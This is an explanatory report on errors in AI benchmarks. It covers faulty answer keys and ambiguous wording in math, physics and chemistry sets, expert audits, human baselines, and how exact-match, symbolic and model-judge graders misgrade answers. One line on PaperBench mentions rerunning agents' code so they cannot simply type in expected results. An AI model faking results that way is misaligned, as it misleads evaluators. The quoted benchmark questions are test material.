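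Reviewers who differ from one another are more likely to catch different flaws. If one solves the problem and another, from a neighbouring field, only looks for unstated conventions, together they may miss fewer flaws than they would if their errors were independent. An AI model can also serve as a different kind of reviewer. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 research-level questions by 49 mathematicians, who could all read one another's questions, answers and solutions, and this exposed several errors. An AI review then flagged 16 possible problems, which led to 12 revised questions and three removals. The team later corrected four more answers. Three of the corrected answers matched those OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had given, while for the fourth question both the original answer and the model's were wrong.

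### First Proof: referees instead of an answer key

GPQA and FrontierMath both ask for a short answer, which can be right despite faulty reasoning or wrong because of a slip in the last line. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, asks for complete proofs and has no answer key. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected ten problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research but not yet published. Contributors supplied a full proof of at most eight pages. They also wrote, in advance, a statement of what was new in the proof and how hard it had been to find.

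Another specialist then refereed each human proof for correctness and clarity, and some contributors revised their proofs in response. This tests a problem more thoroughly than comparing final answers, because a false statement or a missing assumption should show up as a step that doesn't follow. Four AI systems attempted the problems in a single run with no human help. Two or three specialists graded each of the 39 solutions much as journal referees would, without knowing which system had written it.

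The refereeing did not remove every ambiguity from the wording. One problem asks for which values of a probability p an inequality holds. The contributors' proof covers only values up to 10⁻⁴⁶. They write that one might suspect the inequality to hold up to 1/3, but that proving this could be as hard as settling a conjecture that has stood for almost 40 years. The problem doesn't specify how much of that range a solution must cover. A human referee can judge what a solution has proved, but a program that compared answers would need a single correct range, which nobody knew.

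AI solutions also help check whether the problems are sound. On a question about random processes, one system found a correct proof that differed from the human one, which is good independent evidence that the claim is true. In June, the best system solved six of the ten problems (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*). In October, First Proof (2026) announced the results for ten new problems. The best system solved nine, and every problem had a correct solution from at least one system.

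In First Proof, contributors suggested both the specialist who refereed their proof and the candidates for grading the AI solutions. This is a weakness because people in a small field know whom to recommend, but they tend to recommend colleagues who think as they do. The method also requires many referees. First Proof used 30 for ten problems, and at that rate a set the size of Humanity's Last Exam would need 7,500.

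A computer can judge the answers if the problems are written in a formal language. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) contains 68 open problems and requires a proof or disproof of each in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Nobody knew the answers in advance, so there was no answer key that could be wrong. People still have to check whether the formal version of each problem means the same as the original. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, and four other models scored zero.

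### What a human baseline can show

A human baseline is the score people achieve on the same questions as the model. Developers mostly use it to say whether a model has overtaken human experts, but it also provides some evidence of whether the questions are sound. If people who had no part in writing a question reach the expected answer, the question can be solved as worded and its answer key is probably right.

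Epoch AI measured a human baseline for FrontierMath by inviting about forty strong mathematics students and specialists to a competition at MIT. Eight teams had four and a half hours for 23 questions and could use the internet, but not AI. According to Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, the average team solved 19%. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22%, or five questions. The human figure rises to 35% if a question counts as solved when any of the eight teams solved it, but that is closer to giving a model eight attempts (pass@8) than the single attempt o4-mini had.

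So there were at least two human baselines, and the model scored above one and below the other. Epoch AI also tried to adjust for the competition's unusual mix of easy and hard questions, which raised the two human figures to about 30% and 52%. But the same adjustment predicted that o4-mini would score 37% on the full benchmark, when it had scored 19%, so Epoch AI put little trust in the adjusted figures.

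Teams in the competition solved about eight of the 23 questions, which confirmed that those questions were sound. The other 15 may have been too hard to solve in four and a half hours, outside the teams' fields, or faulty, and the results give almost no indication of which. If the 23 questions had errors at the rate Epoch AI found a year later, around ten needed correcting. Where the answer key was wrong, a team with the right answer would have received no credit.

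The 81.3% expert score on GPQA Diamond comes from the same experts whose answers helped decide which questions went into the subset. Choosing questions they got right makes their score higher than it would be on new ones. In 2024 OpenAI recruited its own experts, who scored 69.7% on the same questions. *GPQA Diamond* (2026), from insidejob.pages.dev, uses that figure as its baseline. A model scoring 75% would be above or below "expert level" depending on which figure its developer quoted.

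Test conditions matter as much as who takes the test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI system. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, calls for developers to report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they had. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether a low human score reflects hard questions or too little time.

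Individual answers are more useful than the average score for judging whether a question is sound. Suppose ten people answer the question about March, where the key is 8, and seven say 7 while three say 8. Seven people giving the same wrong answer is a strong sign that the wording or the key needs another look, but the 30% score alone would suggest that the question is hard.

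## What expert audits found in finished question sets

An audit is a review of finished tasks that separates a model's errors from faults in the task or the grader. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is well suited to auditing because its organisers published the questions and answers, and the five-minute limit had left many of the answers unverified. At least three outside teams have audited all or part of it. Their estimates of the share of faulty questions range from about a quarter to more than 40%, partly because they looked at different subjects and partly because they counted different things as faults.

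### Chemistry and biology answers that the literature contradicts

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, found some of the expected answers puzzling while testing its agents on HLE's chemistry and biology questions. Its staff then checked the text-only questions with a team of specialists and their own AI tools. The audit, published in July 2025, found that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted the answer in the key for 29% of the questions (± 3.7 points, a 95% confidence interval). *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, a forum post that quotes the audit at length, reproduces some of the disputed questions.

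One question asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The listed answer is oganesson, element 118. FutureHouse objects that physicists have made only five atoms of it, that theory predicts it would be a solid, that it may be too reactive to count as noble, and that published figures for the Earth's noble gases leave it out. The question's contributor could reply that oganesson is in the noble-gas column of the periodic table. A chemist who counts only naturally occurring gases would answer radon. The question is ambiguous because it doesn't specify which definition applies.

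Another question asks how long a single-dose ampule, a small sealed glass container of medicine, remains usable after somebody punctures it in a sterile environment. The answer key gives one hour and cites the United States Pharmacopeia, which sets standards for preparing medicines. FutureHouse, supported by an independent expert, reads the standard as applying the one-hour limit to single-dose vials and requiring an ampule's contents to be used immediately. The question's wording is clear enough, but the key is probably wrong. A slide from a meeting of California's pharmacy regulator can give the impression that the one-hour limit also applies to ampules, and FutureHouse found that AI research tools often reach HLE's answer through that slide. The tools are then marked correct for what may be the contributor's own mistake, which is a false acceptance.

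A third example is weaker because FutureHouse found no source that contradicts the answer key. The key says that adult snakeflies have been recorded feeding on nectar. FutureHouse could not find such a record, although it found several for related insects.

FutureHouse's measure can overcount or undercount wrong answers. HLE accepted answers based on unpublished research, so an answer that conflicts with the literature may still be right. A wrong answer on a subject nobody has written about will not conflict with anything. FutureHouse released the questions that passed its checks as a smaller set, HLE Bio/Chem Gold. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* notes that the audit combined human review with AI analysis, so tools like those the set is meant to test also helped choose its questions.

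### Why 18% and 25% can describe the same questions

HLE's organisers responded with another expert review, this time of a subset covering biology, chemistry and health. Phan and colleagues report that experts disagreed with about 18% of the subset, slightly more than the 15.4% they had estimated for the whole public set. They put the figure at 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question, a rule they consider close to FutureHouse's. Under that rule, their result nearly matches the lower end of FutureHouse's range, 25.3%.

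To illustrate the rule's effect, suppose 20 of 100 questions are faulty and three experts examine every question. Each expert, independently of the other two, disputes 70% of the faulty questions and wrongly disputes 10% of the sound ones.

| Experts who must object | Faulty questions flagged | Sound questions flagged | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 19 | 22 | 41 |
| At least two | 16 | 2 | 18 |
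| All three | 7 | 0 | 7 |

The same experts reviewing the same questions produce a fault rate of 41%, 18% or 7%, depending on how many of them must object before a question counts as faulty. Requiring one objection gives 41% and catches nearly every faulty question, but more than half of the flagged questions are sound. Requiring two gives 18%, which is close to the true rate of 20% only because the number of sound questions flagged is close to the number of faulty ones missed. Comparing two audits therefore requires knowing how many people examined each question and how many had to object.

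The organisers also argue that an 18% disagreement rate is normal for difficult benchmarks, noting that physicians often disagree about complex health questions. This is a reasonable defence of the contributors' competence but a weaker defence of the questions, because HLE's rules required each question to have one objectively correct answer. A question that informed specialists regularly answer differently doesn't belong in a closed-ended test, even when most of them agree with the key.

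### HLE-Verified: 668 kept, 1,143 revised, 689 unresolved

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions and tried to repair the faulty ones. The team works at Alibaba and later tested Alibaba's Qwen models, among others, on the revised set.

In the first stage, outside specialists separately judged each question, its answer and the contributor's worked solution. Several AI models also attempted the question up to eight times. If all the strong models failed, experts might review the question again, but the team did not treat agreement among models as proof that the answer key was right. Internal reviewers then passed a question only if they had positive evidence that both its wording and its answer were sound. Only 668 questions passed unchanged.

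In the second stage, two expert teams independently proposed corrections to questions that looked repairable, starting with the wording, then the solution, then the answer. AI models generated further proposals, and a final expert chose one version or combined several. Each repair had to preserve what the question was meant to test. This stage produced 1,143 revised questions.

Zhai and colleagues released the other 689 questions as an "uncertain" set. Each has labels for the source of the doubt and the expertise needed to resolve it. Some depend on non-standard assumptions or on an authoritative source that the team didn't have, and the experts could not agree on others. But the 689 are not necessarily all faulty. The second stage covered only mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, so many questions from other fields are in the set simply because the team was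 not equipped to settle them.

Some of the 1,143 revised questions needed changes only to the worked solution, which doesn't affect scoring. The models' scores allow a rough estimate of how many had changes to the wording or answer. GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points on the full text-only set and 38.04 points on the questions with those changes. If its results on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions make up 9.95/38.04, or 26%, of the set. The same calculation for the other six models in the results gives between 24% and 29%. So roughly a quarter of the text-only questions had a fault in the wording or answer key that the team thought it could fix.

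| Model | All text questions, original | All text questions, HLE-Verified | Revised questions, original | Revised questions, HLE-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

Every model scored higher on the revised questions, and on the full set no model overtook another. The faults had made the models look much less able and more overconfident than they were, but had not favoured any one developer. GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 after the revision.

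In each of the five subjects, at least about 70% of the faults in the answers were wrong answers rather than incomplete, vague or badly formatted ones, and in biology and medicine the figure was 97%. The types of fault in the wording varied more by subject. In computer science, 95% concerned notation or formatting. In physics, the largest group (57%) was ambiguous, contradictory or underspecified statements, though that percentage is based on a small number of questions.

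An audit's corrections can also be debatable. One question concerns speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by letting a smaller model draft text that the larger one accepts or rejects. It asks what acceptance rate to expect when, as a sanity check, the same model does both jobs. The original answer was less than 1, because graphics chips perform the two jobs with slightly different arithmetic and the results don't match perfectly. Zhai and colleagues classed this as a wrong answer and changed it to exactly 1, which is correct in theory. An engineer who has run this check on real hardware might still prefer the original. Adding "ignoring rounding differences" to the question would have made 1 the clear answer. With only the key changed, people who account for those differences are marked wrong.

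### Three kinds of error in six physics benchmarks

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) covered the most benchmarks of these audits, all of them in physics. The audit began because physicists were reporting that AI models helped them considerably, yet the models scored low on physics benchmarks. A team led from Yale University recruited faculty members and graduate researchers to examine questions in their own subfields.

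Three of the six benchmarks, UGPhysics, PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, draw on existing exercises and exams. Specialists wrote original questions for the other three. HLE-Physics is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, CMT-Benchmark covers condensed matter theory, and CritPt contains problems the size of a small research project. The audit used only text questions with a definite final answer.

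The auditors put each apparent failure into one of three classes:

- A benchmark error is a fault in the question or the reference answer. It includes wrong answers, contradictory conditions, ambiguity, and missing assumptions that a reader could not work out from the question.
- A grader error means that the question and the reference answer are sound and the model's answer is right, but the grader rejected it.
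- A model error means that the question and the reference answer are sound and the model's answer is wrong.

The table shows how many cases fell into each class for each benchmark. The model was GPT-5.6-Sol, which OpenAI has since replaced with its GPT-6 series. CMT-Benchmark and CritPt have no figures for grader errors because the auditors could not see how the original graders judged individual questions.

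| Benchmark | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | n/a | 2 |
| CritPt | 21 | n/a | 5 |

Some of the rejected questions have obvious faults. One in PRISM-Physics asks how long an electron took to travel from emission to detection and offers 330, 66 or 33 nanoseconds as possible answers, but it gives neither a distance nor a speed. GPT-5.6-Sol replied that the information was insufficient, and the grader marked this wrong because the answer key listed 33 nanoseconds.

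An HLE question about the apparent angles between four stars asks for the ratio of 1 − cos θ for one pair to 1 − cos θ for another. The answer key gave −√2, but a cosine is never greater than 1, so the ratio cannot be negative. The contributor had derived the right expression and then made an error in the last line. The correct value is 2 − √2. HLE's organisers had asked reviewers to check that an answer made sense as a possible response. Reviewers who made that check would have caught this error without solving the problem.

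The grader errors on PHYBench have a different cause. Its grader compares how two formulas are written, so it can mark a correct answer wrong if it is written differently from the reference. In one problem, the model has to find the tension in a rope that ties three identical balls together on a smooth surface, with a fourth ball resting on top. Each ball weighs P. GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), and the reference answer was (√6/18)P. These are equal, since multiplying the top and bottom of the first by √6 gives √6P/18, but the grader gave the model's answer zero out of 100. Forty of the 56 PHYBench questions that the auditors reviewed had failed because of grader errors.

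Some of the genuine failures also depended on the wording. In an HLE question about vacuum diagrams, which physicists use in calculations about particles, the model correctly found the symmetry factors 48, 16 and 128 in all four attempts, but then added their reciprocals instead of the numbers themselves. Ansari and colleagues classify this as answering a related question. Physicists sometimes use "symmetry factor" to mean the reciprocal, so this failure may have more to do with convention than with physics.

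### How much of the rise comes from dropping questions

After the audit, GPT-5.6-Sol's average accuracy over four attempts (mean@4) rose on every benchmark. On HLE-Physics it went from 47.3% to 78.7%. But the team had removed 86 of the 202 questions. The model had failed all 86 in a separate run of up to five attempts, so removing them would raise its score even if they were not faulty.

A score of 47.3% means the model passed about 95.5 of the 202 questions per run. If all those passes were on the 116 questions that remained, deleting the other 86 would raise the score to 95.5/116, or 82.3%, even if the model's answers stayed the same. The actual score was slightly lower, at 78.7%, which could be due to random variation or to passes on some of the deleted questions.

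The next table repeats the calculation for all six benchmarks. Its fourth column shows the highest score that deletion alone could have produced.

| Benchmark | Questions before and after | Score before | Highest score from deletion alone | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% | 82.3% | 78.7% |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0% | 100% | 92.1% |
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5% | 30.5% | 90.2% |
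| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0% | 17.6% | 94.6% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% | 62.2% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% | 41.9% | 87.5% |

For HLE-Physics and UGPhysics, then, deletion could account for the entire rise. The 78.7% estimates how often the model solves the remaining questions, and is not evidence that it can solve the 86 that the team removed. If those 86 were repaired and put back, the model would score between 45% on the full set, if it solved none of them, and 88%, if it solved all of them. Ansari and colleagues note that in many cases the model had reached a correct solution although the reference answer was wrong. That makes the lower end unlikely, but the true figure could be almost anywhere else in that range.

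The audit's result also depends on the 86 questions really being faulty. Physics doctoral students judged them after seeing the model's response and a preliminary review written by an AI, either of which could have swayed them. Two students independently reviewed 84 of the 98 failed HLE questions and chose the same class for 60. In 13 of the 24 disagreements, one blamed the question and the other blamed the model. A third reviewer decided each of these. Even if all 13 went back into the set as sound questions that the model had failed, its score would be about 71%, still well above 47.3%. The audit's claim that many of the questions were bad holds even then, but the exact corrected score is not very reliable.

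CMT-Benchmark provides much better evidence of hidden ability. Specialists found faults in 30 of its 50 questions, repaired 29 and removed one, and the score rose by 26 points. Removing one question could add barely a point, and the same grader marked the answers before and after, so nearly all of the rise must come from the repairs, apart from some random variation between runs. One repaired question, about a simple model of a magnet, originally left out the magnet's number of dimensions, and the truth of one of its statements depended on this. After the repair, the reference answer and the model's answer both changed, and they then agreed.

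The repairs could have made some questions easier, because stating an assumption leaves the model less to work out. The instructions allowed auditors to add only the information needed for a unique answer. One specialist handled each question and the project team reviewed the revised files, but it still takes judgement to decide whether an addition only clarifies a question or also helps the model answer it.

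Scores rose by more than 60 points on both PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, but deleting questions accounts for only about four or five of those points. Most of the rest comes from accepting answers that the original graders had wrongly rejected.

### CritPt before and after the wording changed

The Yale-led auditors found benchmark errors in 21 of the 56 CritPt problems they examined (38%), close to the 42% that Epoch AI found in FrontierMath. Lack of time was probably not the main reason for the errors in CritPt, since Epoch AI reports that experts spent an average of more than 40 hours reviewing each problem. It describes the problems as comparable to a first research project.

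The task in one of the 21 is to calculate, to three decimal places, the lowest energy of the Kitaev honeycomb model, a theoretical magnet whose atoms sit on a hexagonal grid. The interaction strength between neighbouring atoms is 1, but the question doesn't specify which quantities this number multiplies. Physicists describe the magnetism of each atom either with Pauli matrices or with spin operators, which are half as large. The energy involves a product of two of them, so the two conventions give answers that differ by a factor of four. A specialist fixed the question by writing out the formula in full.

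However, faulty wording was not the main reason for CritPt's low scores. In tests by Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.6-Sol solved 32.3% of the 70 problems. It scored 82.6% when Ansari and colleagues gave it their 56 problems with the original wording. Repairing 19 problems and removing two raised that score by only about five points.

The 32.3% and 82.6% scores came from tests that differed in at least four ways. The auditors used 56 problems instead of 70, a different grader, and a different answer key, which they had to derive themselves because CritPt's official solutions are private. Ansari and colleagues also let GPT-5.6-Sol work with tools in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, while Artificial Analysis runs the problems without an agent harness.

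The choice of problems can't explain much of the gap. The model's 32.3% score is equivalent to passing 22.6 of the 70 problems. Even if all of those had been among the 56, its score there would have been 40%, leaving a remaining gap of more than 40 points. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation and point to the grader errors they found on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics. Their figures don't separate the effect of grading from that of the tools, and tools can help a lot with problems that require long calculations.

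Ansari and colleagues ran Gemini 3.1 Pro without tools, and its score rose from 17.7% to 54.6% on the 54 problems left after the repairs. Selecting those problems could have raised its score to 23% at most, so about 32 points of the rise came from some mixture of new answers, new grading and repaired wording. This is limited evidence that tools were not the only reason GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose.

The new answer key also needs some scrutiny, since a single specialist derived each answer and could use AI tools. Where the specialist and the model reached the same hard-to-guess result, the answer is probably right, unless the specialist relied on a similar model. In a separate audit, Anthropic obtained expert corrections to 31 CritPt problems, and its Claude Fable 5.1 then achieved a similar score, 88.4%, with a different judge and more attempts per problem.

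CritPt now has a revised dataset, CritPt v2. Artificial Analysis still shows results for the original on a separate page, but the overall index described in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* uses a hard subset of the new version.

High scores on repaired questions don't show that a model can do a physicist's research. Ansari and colleagues also tested AI agents on several open problems in theoretical physics, using a kind of system that had succeeded on open mathematical conjectures. The agents had not fully solved any of the physics problems.

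### What auditors miss when they review only failures

To save the experts' time, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only failed questions on four of the six benchmarks. The auditors therefore didn't check 252 of the 502 questions in those sets, where the original graders had accepted the model's answer. An audit of this kind can't find answers that were wrongly accepted. Each fault it finds either turns a failure into a pass or removes a failure from the test, so the corrections nearly always raise the score.

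Of the 116 HLE-Physics questions that remained, the model had passed 104 in the audit run. It had failed the other 12, but the auditors judged those questions and their keys sound. Nobody checked the 104, which make up 90% of the "validated" set. If some of them have a wrong key and the model made the same mistake, as AI tools did with the ampule question, its answers still count as correct.

The UGPhysics scores give indirect evidence of passes on faulty questions. Before the audit, GPT-5.6-Sol passed an average of 83 of the 100 questions per run. The auditors removed 18 as faulty, leaving 82, so on average at least one pass per run was on a question they considered faulty. The real number is probably higher, because the model later passed only about 75 of the remaining 82 per run. If it had done equally well on them under the old grader, seven or eight of the original 83 passes were on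 faulty questions. Passes on questions with a wrong answer key were false acceptances, and on questions with missing information, the model had at best guessed what the author wanted.

HLE-Verified avoided this gap by examining every question. On the questions it revised, the models had originally scored between 8% and 20%, and some of those passes must have depended on a wrong answer key. Correcting the key turned those passes into failures, but many more failures became passes, so the overall result doesn't show them.

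Checking every question is expensive, so some teams review the questions that models failed and only a sample of those they answered correctly. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, had experts review the 20 multiple-choice questions that the fewest models solved and 20 that all 21 models solved. *From Small to Large* (2026), which used an AI model to audit medical questions, included 60 chosen at random from those that all twelve tested models had answered correctly, and mixed them with the failures so that the auditor couldn't tell them apart. Samples of this size can reveal a common fault but can't rule out a rare one. If reviewers found nothing wrong with 60 randomly chosen questions, up to about 5% of all such questions could still be faulty, at a 95% confidence level. With 20 questions, the limit is about 14%.

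## How answers are checked

On two of the benchmarks in the Yale-led physics audit, most of the failures the auditors reviewed were correct answers that the grader had rejected. Graders range from a program that compares two strings of characters to a lawyer who reads two contracts and picks the better one. A simple program is cheap to run and always grades the same response the same way, but it accepts only the forms of a correct answer that its programmer expected.

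### One distance, four graders

Suppose a question reads: "Thunder arrives 4.4 seconds after the lightning. Sound travels at 340 metres per second. How far away was the lightning?" Multiplying the two gives 1,496 metres, and the author recorded "1.5 km" as the reference answer. The question doesn't specify a unit or how far to round, and the author would accept any correct distance. The table shows how four graders might treat five responses. The last response comes from a model that used 343 metres per second, a common textbook value, instead of the given speed.

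| Response | Correct? | Exact match | Number within 1% | Symbolic equivalence | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 km. | yes | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| 1500 m | yes | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| 1496 m | yes | fail | fail | fail | probably pass |
| 1.5 m | no | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| 1.51 km | no | fail | pass | fail | uncertain |

Exact match rejects all three correct responses, one of them because of a full stop. It rarely accepts a wrong answer unless the reference answer is wrong too.

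A numerical check extracts a number x from the response and accepts it if |x − r| ≤ t|r|, where r is the reference number and t is the tolerance. With r = 1.5 and t = 1%, anything from 1.485 to 1.515 passes. The check in the table ignores units, so it wrongly rejects 1500 m and wrongly accepts 1.5 m as the distance to the lightning. Converting every response to kilometres first would fix both errors and let 1496 m pass, but 1.51 km would still pass.

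A tolerance that suits a measurement can be wrong for a count. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested a checker with a relative tolerance of 0.01%. The checker rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference answer was below 10,000, but accepted every such answer from 10,000 upwards, because the error was then within the tolerance. With this tolerance, a twelve-digit answer to a FrontierMath problem could be off by ten million and still pass.

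A symbolic checker converts the response and the reference answer into mathematical expressions and tests whether they are equal, for example by simplifying their difference to zero. If it handles units, it treats 1.5 km and 1500 m as the same quantity. It would also have recognised the equivalent formulas that PHYBench's grader marked wrong. But it rejects 1496 m when the reference answer is 1500 m, because the two are not equal. It can also accept unfinished answers. If the reference answer were 1496 m, the response "340 × 4.4 m" would pass even though the model had not done the multiplication.

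Checkers vary widely in how often they accept correct answers written in a different form. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their meaning and ran four checkers on the rewritten answers. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers they were designed to handle. Two settings of the same software library disagreed on half of the pairs of original and rewritten answers. In the library's default setting, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of these failures. For example, it accepted ½ but rejected ½ followed by a full stop.

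Xin also tested answer formats that some checkers don't claim to support. Two checkers accepted every answer with an added unit, and a third accepted half. One checker accepted all answers in scientific notation and two accepted none, so "1.5 × 10³ m" could pass or fail depending on the checker. These percentages are not error rates for any benchmark, because models don't write a full stop after every answer.

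*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) collects results from 58 studies on the errors checkers make when grading models' own responses. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that the checker accepts. In mathematics, rule-based checkers had a precision of at least 0.99 and an average recall of 0.86 to 0.93. On general science questions, recall fell to between 0.35 and 0.58. At a recall of 0.5, a model that answered 80% of the questions correctly would score about 40%.

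### The judge for Humanity's Last Exam

A model judge can recognise a right answer in a form that nobody programmed it to expect. For the published scores on Humanity's Last Exam, Phan and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini. Each tested model had to give an explanation, an answer and a confidence score. The judge received the question, the response and the reference answer, and then worked through four fields:

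1. It copied out the final answer, or wrote "None" if the response contained no definite one.
2. It explained whether that answer differed from the reference answer in any way that mattered.
3. It answered "yes" if the two matched or a numerical answer was within "a small margin of error". It answered "no" if it found any inconsistency or ambiguity.
4. It copied the model's confidence score, or entered 100 if there was none.

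In the example Phan and colleagues give, the reference answer is cos(π/n) / [2(1 + cos(π/n))] and the model's answer is cot(π/n) / [2 cot(π/2n)]. The judge used a half-angle identity to show that they are equal, whereas an exact-match check would have marked the model's answer wrong.

On the lightning question, such a judge would extract "1496 m", convert it and probably accept it, since it differs from 1.5 km by only 0.3%. It would reject 1.5 m. The answer 1.51 km differs by 0.7%, and the judge might accept or reject it because Phan and colleagues don't define a small margin. To avoid this ambiguity, an author has to state the required precision in the question and the tolerance in the judge's instructions.

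Phan and colleagues told the judge not to solve the problem itself or argue for any answer other than the reference. This stops the judge from replacing an expert's answer with its own mistake, but it also means that the judge applies the answer key even when the key is wrong. Because the judge compares only final answers, it accepts a correct answer that the model reached through bad reasoning. Confidence defaults to 100, so a wrong answer with no confidence score is treated as if the model had reported 100.

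The grader seems to have rejected correct answers fairly rarely on this test, since the Yale-led audit found only four such cases among the physics questions.

### Why the judge needs the reference answer

A judge without a reference answer has to decide whether a response is true, which can be as hard as answering the question. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the reference helps, using Scott's π, which is 0 when two graders agree only as often as chance and 1 when they always agree. On hard competition mathematics, DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, reached 0.72 without the reference answers and 0.98 with them. A model about 400 times smaller reached 0.97 when given the reference answers.

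That test compared the judges with a program, Math-Verify. Xin later found that the program's settings reject many correct rewrites. The high figures therefore measure how closely the judges agreed with Math-Verify, which isn't quite the same as their accuracy.

Chandak and colleagues also hand-graded 800 responses to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, with the multiple-choice options removed. Even small models that were given the reference answer agreed with the human graders almost as often as two humans agreed with each other. When two leading models graded without it, more than 80% of their errors were wrong answers marked correct. The human graders were not specialists in every subject and also relied on the reference answers, so if a reference answer was wrong, human and model graders would probably have made the same mistake.

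Multiple choice can hide ambiguity. When the team removed the options, many of the questions no longer had a single definite answer, and more than half of them had to be dropped. Giving a judge one reference answer doesn't resolve that ambiguity. If a task asks for any network of points that contains a loop, a correct response may look nothing like the author's example, so the grader should test for the loop instead. Programming benchmarks similarly check what the submitted code does, using tests the model can't see.

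### How often model judges agree with experts

*QuArch* (2025), a benchmark on computer architecture, measured how often its AI judge agreed with specialists. Eleven specialists graded 925 free-text responses as correct, partly correct or incorrect, with up to three specialists grading each response. The judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave the same grade as the specialists' consensus 89.4% of the time, about as often as the specialists agreed with one another.

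An agreement rate doesn't show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, gives the full breakdown of agreements and disagreements for a judge that matched human raters on 88.3% of answers. The raters were two of the researchers, who used official answers.

| | Raters: correct | Raters: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
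| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge rejected 15% of the answers the raters considered correct (10.8 of 72.0) and accepted 3% of those they considered incorrect (0.9 of 28.0). A model whose true accuracy was 72% would have scored 62%. Some of the rejected answers were factually right but left out detail, which an overall agreement rate would not show.

Other AI judges are too lenient. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o graded AI-written work for a Polish legal examination. Although it had the grading criteria and the correct legal analysis, it scored every piece higher than the official committee did and missed many of the weaknesses the committee had noted. In an example from *RealMath-Eval* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro gave a student's trigonometry solution 11 marks out of 14, while the solution earned 2 under the expert rubric, though the researchers picked this example because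 the gap was so large.

Judges can be too lenient or too strict, and the studies that Gupta and Joshi collected don't support a simple rule that they are strict with short answers and lenient with long ones. On one set of mathematics problems, a model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers. In another experiment, a model accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. The direction of a judge's errors has to be measured on the benchmark in question.

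Testers also need to repeat that measurement whenever the judge changes. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that updates to a model have shifted its severity by up to 133 points out of 1,000. The experts must grade without seeing an earlier grade, because people who see one tend to agree with it. The judge also needs to be checked on the kind of answers it will grade. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, the correlation between judge and human scores for the correctness of the result was 0.76 on solutions written by people and 0.62 on solutions written by models. Checking the judge only on human solutions would have overstated how well it grades model solutions.

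Graders disagree more on finer scales. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared model judges with five experts and found that they agreed exactly 89% and 92% of the time on two labels, but only 66.7% of the time on a five-level score. Nearly all the differences were by one level. This is one reason to break the grading of a long piece of work into many small pass-or-fail decisions.

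### Rubrics and the case of PaperBench

A scoring rubric is a list of criteria, each worth some share of the marks. The grader decides which criteria a response meets, and a formula turns those decisions into a score. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025) uses rubrics to grade AI agents on reproducing the results of published AI research papers, which takes specialists at least several days. The agent receives the paper and has to write all the code itself, without looking at the original code.

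The benchmark covers 20 papers and has 8,316 criteria. Starace and colleagues wrote each rubric with one of the paper's authors, which took several weeks per paper. They began with a broad requirement, such as reproducing the main contributions, and split it into smaller ones until an expert who knew the paper could check each in under 15 minutes. The smallest requirements are pass or fail, and there are three types:

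- Code development asks whether the code appears to implement some part of the method correctly.
- Execution asks whether a particular step actually ran.
- Result match asks whether the output supports a particular finding in the paper.

Before grading, Starace and colleagues copied the agent's work to a clean machine and ran it again, so that the agent couldn't just type in the expected results.

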